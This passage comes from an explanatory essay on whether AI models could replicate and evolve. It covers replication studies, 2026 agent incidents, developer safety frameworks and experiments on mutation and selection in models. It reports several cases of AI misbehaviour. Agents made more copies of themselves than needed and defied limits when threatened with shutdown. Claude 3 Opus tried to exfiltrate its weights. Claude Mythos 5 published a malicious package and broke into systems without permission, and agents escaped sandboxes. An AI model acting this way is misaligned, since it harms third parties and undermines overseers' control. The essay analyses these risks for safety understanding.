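machines, counting the one Opus started from. And since Qwen's success rate fell at later steps, even this is slightly too high.

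Opus could keep installing copies of Qwen, and might install about 81 in 100 attempts. But the total would grow by a fairly steady amount with each attempt instead of multiplying, and it would mostly stop growing if Anthropic cut off access to Opus.

### Whether models want to replicate

RepliBench and the Palisade experiments tell models to do the task, so they measure ability. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* never mentions copying in its instructions, so it tests whether models are inclined to copy themselves. It found that over half of 21 models replicated uncontrollably, but that result depends a lot on what the researchers counted.

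In the first scenario, the agent provides an online service and has to keep its workload at a healthy level. The normal solution is to start more copies of the service, and an agent completes the task only if it expands to at least three copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* therefore counts some replication as correct and measures "overuse", the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than it needed. In the second scenario, the agent tries to keep the service available while an automatic process keeps shutting copies down. Each model had ten trials in each scenario.

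| Model | Overuse under heavy load | Overuse when copies were being shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 0% |

The models' rankings almost reverse between the two scenarios. If some models had a stronger drive to replicate, they should have ranked high in both. The second scenario may also inflate the count of copies, because an agent that keeps replacing deleted copies will make many of them. The agent was told to keep the service running, so it could have been just following instructions.

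In the first scenario, the researchers also tried forbidding the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in two trials instead of nine, while a version of Qwen3 32B still replicated in nine out of ten. The paper describes the Claude models as complying perfectly, but according to its table, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in all ten trials.

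When the researchers added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini replicated in three trials instead of two. They call this a "concerning tendency" to ignore limits when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial is weak evidence for that. The number of trials with overuse rose from none to two, which could also easily be chance.

Another conclusion, that step-by-step reasoning makes models less reckless, holds only in the first scenario. In the second, overuse occurred in 70% of Qwen3 32B's trials with reasoning and 40% of those without. Yet the version without reasoning has the higher risk score in the paper, 0.85 against 0.70. Under the paper's published formula, a model with 40% overuse can't score above 0.70, so the two scores may have been swapped.

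The hosted models also ran outside the cluster, so their "replicas" didn't include their weights. The study shows that some agents make more copies than a job needs, which could be expensive and disruptive, but it is weak evidence that models have a goal of spreading.

As of its December 2025 report, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves, though their measured ability to do so had risen sharply. Its tests covered models released up to October 2025.

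Earlier that year, AISI had suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, might be holding models back. It based this partly on experiments like the 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues. According to Air and colleagues' summary of that study, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its supposed weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the comparison group was 0.5%.

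These findings are compatible. The 2024 study shows that a model can be led to make such an attempt under quite specific conditions, and AISI's results suggest that models don't usually do so without them. Air and colleagues point out that developers are training agents to pursue longer tasks, and an agent that has to finish a long task does better if nobody shuts it down. That is a reason to expect more attempts from future models, though it remains a prediction. A model's own inclination also matters less if a person tells it to spread.

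### What has happened outside experiments

AI agents broke into real computer systems several times in 2026, but no model was reported to have copied its own weights in the incidents described here.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the four break-ins it had found by then by Claude models during misconfigured security exercises. In each run, a single instance of Claude worked for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the exercise.

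The most serious incident involved some of the skills in RepliBench. Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It failed to get the money but found a free alternative. It then published a malicious software package that 15 real-world systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had no permission to use these machines. It did all this to solve the exercise, and its weights stayed with Anthropic.

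AISI had a similar incident while testing Mythos 5. Its blog describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others install), but doesn't list replication among them.

Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and that a different swarm took over a German wiki page. A swarm can form without a model copying itself, since a company can run many instances from one set of weights. Fortune doesn't describe any theft or copying of weights. Air and colleagues say that an earlier incident, in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox, involved no weight transfer or replication.

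The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that large-scale replication hasn't happened, because thousands of copies would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about single attempts. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth of its incidents, from January 2026. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. But no company can search the records of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

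### How developers classify self-replication

While the measured abilities have improved, the leading developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety frameworks. These frameworks set out which abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" in a research category. It covers a model surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, whether or not a human asked it to. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that copied itself to a few servers would fall far short of that threshold.

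Research categories are separate from the framework's three tracked categories, which are biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each tracked category has set thresholds, and OpenAI says it won't release a model that crosses a threshold until adequate safeguards are in place. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI previously tracked replication as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, but now considers the threat model too immature to track.

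The change removes less than it seems to, because the definition excludes replication that relies on abilities from a tracked category. An agent that spreads by breaking into servers, as Palisade's did, uses hacking skills that OpenAI assesses under cybersecurity. Fortune reports that GPT-6 Astra has already reached the "critical" level in that category. The change mainly leaves out agents that spread without sophisticated hacking, for instance by renting servers with money they have earned.

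OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, deals with loss of control more broadly. The highest of its three loss-of-control tiers describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. For example, such a model "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to the threat METR describes, but OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

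Anthropic has moved in the same direction. According to Air and colleagues, its Responsible Scaling Policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The October 2024 version turned it into a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and the February 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists three later updates, the last in May 2026, and its summaries of them don't mention replication. The company still considers in its risk reports whether a model could copy itself out.

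There is a reasonable case for these changes, because replication does little harm by itself and a company may learn more by testing for hacking or for the ability to evade monitoring. But OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is easier to meet now than it was in April 2025, since researchers have measured how often models can install working copies and how far those copies spread. OpenAI says it will move replication into the tracked categories if the evidence becomes strong enough. It leaves that decision to periodic reviews and doesn't name a test result that would require it.

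## Why exact copies do not evolve and damaged copies tend to fail

If every copy has the same abilities as the original, a chain of replicas that is too weak to keep going will stay too weak. It would be far more worrying if later copies spread better than earlier ones, as happens when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without anyone designing the resistance. According to the objection, AI models can't do the same, because exact copies give natural selection no differences to act on and damaged copies don't work.

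The claim that damaged copies tend to fail holds for ordinary computer programs and for the tiny models that Hintze tested, but large language models usually keep working after a small random error. The conclusion that copying weight files doesn't lead to evolution is better supported, because such errors are rare, seldom helpful and often not passed on.

### The conditions for evolution

The biologist Richard Lewontin's list of conditions for evolution by natural selection is probably the most commonly cited, according to Godfrey-Smith (2007) in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) requires that individuals vary, that different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

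These conditions don't require genes, cells or even life. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and some of the resulting molecules were copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. Both the mutant and the original doubled every minute without the chemical, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. There is no obvious reason in principle why files on computers couldn't evolve too.

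Natural selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. So selection could act on an AI population even if it had plenty of computers.

Identical weight files lack the variation that evolution requires. Suppose 1,000 replicas have the same weights, and half of them happen to run on fast machines and produce twice as many copies as the other half. The extra copies have the same weights as all the others, so the next generation is no better at copying.

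Selection could still act on a mixture of models. If replicas of Qwen and GLM were both spreading and GLM spread faster, its share of the population would rise. This is natural selection by Lewontin's definition, but it only changes the proportions of models that developers have already made, and it stops once one model has displaced the others.

### Von Neumann's machine

In lectures from the late 1940s, published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce with heritable errors. His imaginary machine floats among spare parts and has three components. A constructor, A, can build any machine from a written description. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, operates the other two in the right order.

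The machine carries a description of itself. C makes B copy the description, then makes A build a new machine from one of the copies, and attaches another copy to the new machine. A uses the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it, much as an operating system copies a weight file.

Von Neumann then adds a component, D, which does something unrelated to reproduction, and considers what happens if one element changes at random.

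| Where the change occurs | Result |
|---|---|
| In the machine's own A, B or C | The machine usually can't reproduce itself completely |
| In the description of A, B or C | The machine builds an offspring that is sterile |
| In the description of D | The offspring reproduces normally and passes on the change |

He concludes that a random mutation is most probably lethal, but may be harmless and heritable. The objection about AI models covers the lethal mutations but leaves out the harmless, heritable ones. A replicator can survive changes to parts it doesn't need for reproduction, and a large language model stores an enormous amount of information unrelated to copying files.

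Von Neumann suggested that "self-reproduction" should require the ability to undergo heritable mutations, because otherwise a growing crystal would count. By that standard, a model that only makes exact copies of its weight file is more like a crystal than a bacterium.

### Programs that evolved

In the early 1990s, researchers built populations of small programs that did evolve. The ecologist Thomas Ray created the best known of these systems, Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray observes that computer viruses and worms can replicate but are unlikely to evolve. One reason is that ordinary machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly, is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change to a program stops it from working.

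So Ray designed a simulated computer with a language in which programs are more likely to still work after random changes. It has only 32 instructions, roughly comparable to the 20 amino acids in proteins. To jump to another part of memory, a program searches nearby for a matching pattern instead of using an exact numbered location, much as molecules in a cell find each other by shape. Ray also used a simulated computer for safety, because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate.

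The first Tierran program was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. According to Stanford University's *Tierra* page, Ray made the system flip bits at random during copying. Programs competed for processor time and memory, and some soon became parasites on others. Immunity then evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

Avida is a later system of the same type. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) started with programs that could only replicate, and gave extra processor time to any that read numbers, wrote numbers or added two numbers. More than 90% of mutations produced programs that couldn't survive, but within a middle range of mutation rates, the populations still evolved the ability to add in most runs. Below that range, useful changes took too long to appear, and above it, errors destroyed the information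 in a program faster than the program could pass it on. Close to the upper limit, programs often became shorter, which left fewer places for errors to occur.

These results rule out one version of the objection, because they show that a population can evolve even if nine out of ten damaged copies fail, provided that copies are easy to make and numerous enough for the surviving tenth to matter. An Avidian program was about 60 instructions long at the start and took a moment to copy. A model with 27 billion parameters takes minutes or hours to copy, and few computers can run it.

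The programs in Tierra and Avida also couldn't avoid errors, because the systems imposed them. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) write in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* that no replicator in nature or in Avida copies itself without error, since some noise is inevitable. Modern computers, however, copy files almost without error.

### Why files arrive intact

A 54 GB weight file contains 432 billion bits, so a connection that corrupted one bit in every ten billion would leave about 43 wrong bits in each copy. Computers catch almost all such errors with checksums.

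A checksum is a short number that software calculates from a piece of data. The sending machine calculates it before the transfer, and the receiving machine repeats the calculation on what arrives. If the results differ, the data changed on the way and has to be sent again.

The simplest checksum is a sum. For the digits 3, 1, 4, 1 it is 9. If the 4 arrives as a 7, the sum becomes 12 and reveals the error. But if the 3 arrives as a 4 and the 4 as a 3, the sum is still 9 and the error gets through. Better checksums depend on the order of the data as well as its values. If a good checksum is $b$ bits long, the chance that a randomly corrupted file happens to match is about

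$$2^{-b}$$

The chance that a randomly damaged copy passes a 16-bit checksum is one in 65,536. For the 256-bit checksums that people commonly use to verify large downloads, it is about one in $10^{77}$, which is effectively zero.

Network software automatically checks each small packet of data for errors, so an agent that copies its weights over a network gets much of this protection without doing anything. These checks can occasionally miss an error, which a checksum of the whole file would catch.

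Errors can also occur in a computer's memory while a model is running. Many servers have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a flipped bit. *ReaLM* (2025), a paper on hardware faults in language models, treats this method as effective against memory errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) is more cautious and points out that some graphics processors lack full protection.

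An error in memory usually isn't passed on to new copies. It changes the weights that one instance is using but not the file on the disk, so if that instance copies the file, the new copy won't contain the error.

Damage becomes a heritable mutation only if it reaches the stored file before the next copy is made. A checksum calculated after the damage would match the damaged file, so it would not reveal the error, and later copies would inherit it. But if an agent downloads the open weights again instead of copying its own, the new copy has none of the accumulated errors.

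### What one wrong bit does

If the objection is right, a model should stop working when some damage gets through. Huang and colleagues tested this by injecting single-bit errors into three open-weight models with between about 4 and 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 13 kinds of task, including science questions, mathematics and programming, and used about 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

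On average, one wrong bit did little harm. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the mean accuracy over the 13 tasks was as follows.

| Errors in the weights | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| One flipped bit | 64.0% |
| Two flipped bits in the same weight | 61.9% |

One flipped bit in the weights reduced performance on programming more than on most other tasks. The average score of the three models on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 42% to 38%. This matters for a replicator because setting up a copy is mostly programming, but a model that scores four percentage points lower still works.

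The damage from a flipped bit varies widely around this average, depending on which bit flips. Most of these tests used a 16-bit format called float16, in which each number has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent, which sets its rough size, and ten for its digits. If a weight is 0.02, flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than a tenth of a percent, but flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536, to about 1,311, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Many language models instead use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven digit bits. Huang and colleagues found that models recover from errors less well in that format, because a flipped exponent bit can change a number by a much larger factor.

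Huang and colleagues measured this effect for errors in the calculations, not in the weights. On a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping the top exponent bit cut Phi's accuracy from 84% to 63%, where guessing would give about 50%. Flipping any other bit left it above 80%. Flipping the same bit in a weight makes the weight grow by the same factor, so errors in the weights probably follow a similar pattern.

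Models usually keep working after much heavier damage, too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small older model from Meta. Each trial flipped about three in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 bits in a model of this size. Most of the damaged models still performed close to normally, but 26 (5.2%) collapsed. The researchers examined some of these collapses and found single bits that could cause them on their own.

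### The few weights that matter most

A handful of a model's weights can matter far more than the rest. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few of these "super weights" to zero and measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

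In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, which means the model had essentially lost the ability to write. It still answered 60.5% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%, presumably because choosing between four fixed answers is much easier than writing one. Four other models collapsed similarly.

Random damage rarely hits such weights. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine of the smaller OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights stood out on all 1,000 text samples they tried. An error in one random weight has about a 1 in 140 million chance of hitting one of those nine.

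Some models may not have super weights. Subramanian and colleagues found no measurable effect when they removed weights from five further models. But they chose those weights by size alone, whereas in the models that collapsed they used locations that earlier research had found by tracing unusual activity inside the network. They may therefore have removed the wrong weights from the five models.

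Compression can make a single error worse, because one wrong bit in a scaling number can alter a whole group of weights in a quantised file. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares storage formats by flipping one bit in a block of nearly 17 million weights from Llama 3 8B.

| Storage format | Weights changed by one wrong bit |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 |
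| SeedLM | 8 |
| AWQ | 70 |
| S-Quant | 7.31 million |
| Seed-Q | 16.77 million |

The two largest figures come from a simulation of how the error spreads as the software unpacks the file. The objection's claim that copies are either perfect or broken could be close to the truth in a format like Seed-Q, but it isn't in the more common formats.

A large model with one wrong bit will probably still run and could probably still copy itself. It doesn't follow that such errors could drive evolution, since most have no noticeable effect or make the model slightly worse. None of these studies looked for an error that made a model better at replicating.

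Even a helpful error may have too small an effect for selection to spread it. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, luck outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than about $1/N$ in a population of $N$ individuals. In a population of 1,000 replicas, a changed bit would have to increase the number of working copies by more than about 0.1%. A change in the last digit of one weight among 27 billion is unlikely to do that.

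### Models that wrote out their own genome

Hintze's November 2026 paper reports the most direct test of whether language models can evolve. In the main experiments, models reproduced by writing out a text "genome", from which a new model grew, rather than by copying files.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, a program 1,791 characters long. The genome belonged to a network with about 1.2 million parameters that could only write out the genome when given a fixed phrase. Ordinary software ran the program, which built a new network and trained it on the genome. The new network then wrote out its own genome, and the cycle repeated. As in von Neumann's machine, the genome was both the instructions and the thing to be copied.

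Variation arose because language models choose each character at random, according to probabilities they calculate, so they occasionally choose a wrong one. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and collected 20 offspring genomes in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If errors were independent, that is roughly one wrong character in 5,400.

All 17 inexact copies failed. In one, the trained network had a garbled file name, so the surrounding software couldn't find it.

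Hintze then added 1,027 characters of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. The comments corresponded to D in von Neumann's machine. One offspring had a misspelled word in a comment and worked normally. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Some other AI models could also write a genome of this kind. Hintze described the task to nine leading models and seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the leading models and two of the open-weight ones, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, wrote genomes whose offspring also reproduced. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did.

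### A population that evolved to copy exactly

The first genome already copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze built one that copied itself less accurately. Its network had about 27,000 parameters, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The genome also had 48 lines that worked like genes and together determined settings such as the size of the network and how fast it learned. If an error made one of these lines unreadable, the program skipped it, so a mutation could change the settings slightly without breaking anything.

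The population had room for 100 of these replicators. Each received the same amount of computing power per generation, used some of it for its own training, and used the rest to produce offspring. The original had enough left to produce 24. All the offspring went into one pool, and 100 drawn at random formed the next generation. Hintze didn't score the replicators in any other way.

The population nearly died out at first, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 replicators could reproduce in each of the first three generations after the original. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations caused this rise. Each deleted a line break, which merged two gene lines into one unreadable line and disabled both genes. One mutation made the network slightly wider, and the other made it learn two and a half times as fast. All 88 replicators that still worked at the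 end had inherited both mutations.

This is evolution by natural selection in a very small language model. The ability to copy without errors evolved, and each improvement left less variation for selection to act on.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they reproduced, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its network took over the population in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population was extinct in generation 18.

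The genomes could also learn a task, but only with deliberate control over mutation and selection. Hintze gave one line of descent a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A string of 64 letters in the genome determined its moves, and the program deliberately introduced errors only into those letters. At each step, Hintze continued with the best player that could still reproduce. The line played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics card.

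Text that didn't affect survival decayed in the meantime. A different lineage carried an abridged short story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 over 300 steps. Another carried 100 lines of general knowledge, and 26 of them picked up errors.

### When the weights themselves changed

The experiment closest to the claim about terminals left out the retraining. Each replicator was a set of 10,761 weights, and each child received its parent's weights with a few random changes. The weights produced a text of about 2,000 characters, which contained both the program that copied and altered the weights and the moves for the block-catching game. Replicators that caught more blocks had more offspring, as long as their program worked.

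Hintze tested four mutation rates, running 100 populations of 100 replicators at each rate for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a child had about one changed weight on average. At the lowest, only about one child in 31 had any changed weights.

None of the populations improved much. The original handled 50% of the blocks correctly, and its working descendants averaged only 57% to 60%, whatever the mutation rate. At the highest rate, most populations died out in what biologists call a mutational meltdown, in which harmful changes build up faster than selection can remove them.

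The program took up about 70% of the text, so most mutations that changed the text fell in the program, where a change was usually fatal. In the experiment that reached perfect play, the deliberate errors fell only on the game moves. Accidental errors still occurred elsewhere, but on average 16 of every 20 offspring matched their parent exactly outside the game moves.

Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because two stray characters turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer skipped. From then on, every child was identical to its parent. This unexpected change arose independently in all 12 populations.

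Hintze also tried to prevent it by not letting any child identical to its parent reproduce. All 80 populations in that version died out.

### Why selection favours exact copying

An exact copier wins because none of its offspring are duds. Suppose it makes the same number of copies as an error-prone rival, but only a fraction $q$ of the rival's copies work. After $t$ generations, the exact copier's numbers relative to its rival's have grown by a factor of

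$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^t$$

If 90% of the rival's copies work, the exact copier outnumbers it by a factor of about 194 after 50 generations. The rival can catch up only if one of its errors happens to raise its number of copies by more than 11%. Errors might help in the long run, for instance when conditions change, but the error-prone line may be gone by then.

The same pressure acts on living things. According to Hintze, it lowers their mutation rates until chance and the resources needed for accurate copying stop the decline, so they always keep some variation. A computer has no such limit, because an exact copy of a file takes no more resources than an inexact one. A language model that copies its weights from a terminal therefore starts with no mutation, the state the 12 frozen populations eventually reached.

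The argument about selection applies only to accidental errors. A person, or an agent with a reason to, could still change the copies on purpose, for example by fine-tuning them.

It is also uncertain how far the weight experiment applies to real models. Qwen3.6-27B has about 2.5 million times as many weights as Hintze's replicator. That network had memorised one text and had to reproduce its program almost perfectly, since a single wrong character could be fatal. A large model can write a working program in many ways, without relying on one memorised text, and can correct its own mistakes. It also usually still works when one bit is wrong, so the meltdown may happen only in very small models. Exact copying probably has an advantage in large models too, because that requires only that harmful errors outweigh helpful ones.

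## How a copy could differ from the original and still work

A copy doesn't have to be exact to work. Accidental errors rarely produce useful variants, but people routinely alter AI models on purpose by compressing them, training them further or rewriting their instructions, and most of the results work. It is harder to say whether altered copies could make a population of replicas better at spreading, because a copy can work well without being an improvement on its parent.

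| Kind of copy | What changes | Does it work? | What the next copy inherits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | Every weight, by rounding | Usually, down to about 4 bits | The rounded weights | Little or no training |
| Perturbed | Every weight, by a small random amount | Often, in large models | The new weights | Cheap to make, but finding a good one takes many tests |
| Fine-tuned | Some or all weights, by further training | Usually | The new weights | One training run |
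| Taught | All weights, which the child learns from its parent's output | Yes, but much less well | Part of the knowledge | Days on a powerful graphics card, even for a very small model |
| Same weights, new notes | Only text files | Yes | The notes, if the parent passes them on | Almost nothing |

### Quantised copies

Quantisation rounds every weight in a model, so it is a far bigger change than one flipped bit. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) measured how much ability models lose this way by giving 16-bit models and their 4-bit and 3-bit versions six reasoning tests in mathematics, science and programming. The table shows mean scores for two of the models, with a range where different rounding methods gave different results.

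| Model | Original, 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 61.2–73.2% | 45.7–67.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.8% | 74.1–77.3% | 64.4–74.7% |

The larger model lost almost nothing at 4 bits. One version scored 2.5 points higher than the original, but no test had more than 100 questions, so this could easily be luck. The smaller model's score fell 11 points with the simplest kind of rounding but didn't fall at all with the best methods.

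*Towards Green AI* (2026) also found that 8-bit models stayed accurate, while 4-bit results depended on the method and the task. Larger models lost less accuracy, probably because they have more weights to spare. In *Log_bQuant* (2026), one simple 4-bit method made models barely better than random guessing, although their 8-bit versions nearly matched the originals. A 4-bit copy can therefore be almost as good as the original or useless.

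In most of these tests, the model only has to give an answer, whereas setting up a replica takes a long series of tool calls. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested agents that write programs, run them and look at the results. Quantising the agents to 4 bits had little effect on how many problems they solved, but it changed how they worked. One model, Devstral, tried to use its tool 42% of the time before quantisation and 21–27% afterwards.

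A steady final score can also hide damage from quantisation. The agents in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) could make ten failed tool calls in each task, and they recovered from errors equally well with and without quantisation. In one case, quantisation raised the share of calls to tools that weren't on the agent's list from 19.5% to 38.3%, with little effect on the final score. Only 0.18% of the quantised agent's calls to unlisted tools used a name that the original hadn't also made up.

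An agent can usually try again after a mistake in a terminal too, since most failed commands just return an error message. It might get fewer chances on somebody else's computer, though. Rounding also has a limit. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on using tools in Polish and recommends never running them below 3 bits for agent work.

Quantised models also tend to produce longer reasoning. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, the 4-bit versions of Qwen3-30B produced between 4% and 43% more reasoning than the original, and the worst 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B produced almost four times as much. On one test, a 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though 4-bit models produce each token faster. Longer reasoning also fills up the context window, which already caused some of the failures in the Palisade experiments.

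A quantised copy might spread better than the original. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B would score slightly lower on tests than a 16-bit one, but it would transfer over a network four times as fast and could run on a gaming graphics card. If both were spreading, the 4-bit version could outnumber the 16-bit one.

Later copies would inherit this advantage, because copying a quantised file is as exact as copying any other. But the gain happens only once, because rounding the weights to the same values again changes nothing and rounding them further soon ruins the model. Quantisation produces a few dozen working variants at most, too few for natural selection to have much effect.

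### Small random changes to every weight

A program can also alter a copy by adding a small random number to each weight. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 altered versions this way of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested these versions on three reasoning tasks. A typical change was about 0.001, or 5% of a weight of 0.02.

They wanted to know how often a random change helps. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\epsilon$ for the random changes and $s$ for the score on a task, the probability that a change raises the score by at least $m$ is

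$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

This probability rose steadily with the size of the model. Small models mostly got worse, while large models had many better versions close by.

Altering a model's weights can improve it on a particular task because developers adjust the weights to do well on an enormous range of text, and the best compromise for everything is seldom the best setting for any one task. Gan and Isola tested 500 altered versions on seven tasks and found that the versions that improved most on one task, which they describe as specialists, tended to get worse on others.

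They then turned random changes into a training method. It makes up to 5,000 altered versions, keeps the best 50 and decides each answer by a vote among them. With the same computing power for training, it did about as well as standard methods. Part of the gain was superficial. On a test of school mathematics, 19 percentage points came from putting answers into the required format and 12 from solving problems that the original had got wrong. Using only the best version worked much less well than using all 50.

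Hintze's populations with mutating weights soon stopped improving, but large models may not, because each of Hintze's networks had fewer than 11,000 weights. Gan and Isola found that their method did not help a version of GPT-2 with about 9,000 times as many weights, helped a little at 0.5 billion weights, and began to help a lot at about 1.5 billion. Networks as small as Hintze's would probably have stalled whether or not large models do.

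The argument that selection favours exact copying assumes that harmful changes outweigh helpful ones. Gan and Isola's results weaken this argument, because they report that most random changes raised the score on some tasks. But replication takes several skills in a row, and a version that is better at one is likely to be worse at another. I expect the advantage of exact copying to shrink in large models but not to disappear.

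Nobody has shown that a population of large models would evolve in this way. The researchers generated the changes and selected the best versions themselves, and none of the seven tasks involved moving files or installing software. Finding good versions by letting them compete to spread would also be very slow. At 54 minutes per replication, the average in Palisade's chain across four countries, testing 5,000 versions would take more than six months of machine time.

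### Evolution strategies

A technique called evolution strategies repeats this kind of search and builds on the results. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains, a program makes a population of slightly altered models, scores each one on a task, and moves the parent's weights towards the changes that scored well. In a simple version, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

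where $\epsilon_i$ is the random change to the $i$th of $n$ models, $F_i$ is how far that model scored above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The program then makes a new population from the new parent.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight in models with billions of weights. Many researchers had believed this couldn't work because there are so many directions in which to change the weights. The method beat established reinforcement learning methods in several respects, such as coping with rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task.

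Despite its name, the technique isn't natural selection, because the altered models don't copy themselves, people choose what counts as a good score, and the next parent blends many changes instead of being one surviving variant. Hintze makes the same distinction using bus schedules, which people often improve with evolutionary algorithms even though schedules can't reproduce. But the technique shows that small random changes can add up to a better large model when something reliably picks out the good ones, so fragile weights are not what stops large models from evolving.

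### Fine-tuned copies

In fine-tuning, the training software usually calculates how to adjust each weight so that the model does better on a set of examples, rather than changing weights at random. Companies and hobbyists often release fine-tuned models, and copying the files preserves the new weights exactly.

The change can be very small. Gan and Isola mention a 2026 study by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters. By contrast, training all of a large model's weights normally takes several times as much memory as running it, so many machines that could run a copy couldn't fully retrain it.

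A fine-tuned copy can outperform the original. In one of Gan and Isola's experiments, the 50 best altered versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 25,000 solutions to 500 problems. The researchers then trained the original model on solutions to the harder problems. Its score on school mathematics rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, nearly as high as the score from a vote among the 50 versions' answers.

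Hintze discusses a way for a lineage of models to reproduce like this, but did not test it. Each copy would inherit the weights and a corpus of training text. Changes to the corpus would provide the variation, and each copy would require one fine-tuning run. Other researchers have built parts of this, including models that write their own training data and populations of models that software merges and mutates. As far as Hintze knows, nobody has studied a corpus that is itself inherited, mutated and selected.

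Such a lineage might not keep improving, because training on one skill can weaken others, possibly including those a model needs to copy itself. In Hintze's text genomes, anything not under selection slowly decayed. Someone who fine-tunes a model can test it and go back to the old file if the result is worse, but the test has to measure the relevant skills. A mathematics score, for example, is not a good measure of whether a model can set up a server.

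### Teaching a new model from scratch

A copy takes the most resources to make when it is a new model that learns everything from its parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pretrained language models. The model was too small to write a replicating program, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to output a genome that contained one.

The child had the same design as its parent but started with random weights. The program in the genome collected text that the parent wrote without a prompt and trained the child to match the parent's probability for each possible next token. Occasionally, it also trained the child on the genome.

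Hintze measured how much ability the child recovered on seven benchmarks. The measure takes account of the fact that a model can get some answers right by guessing:

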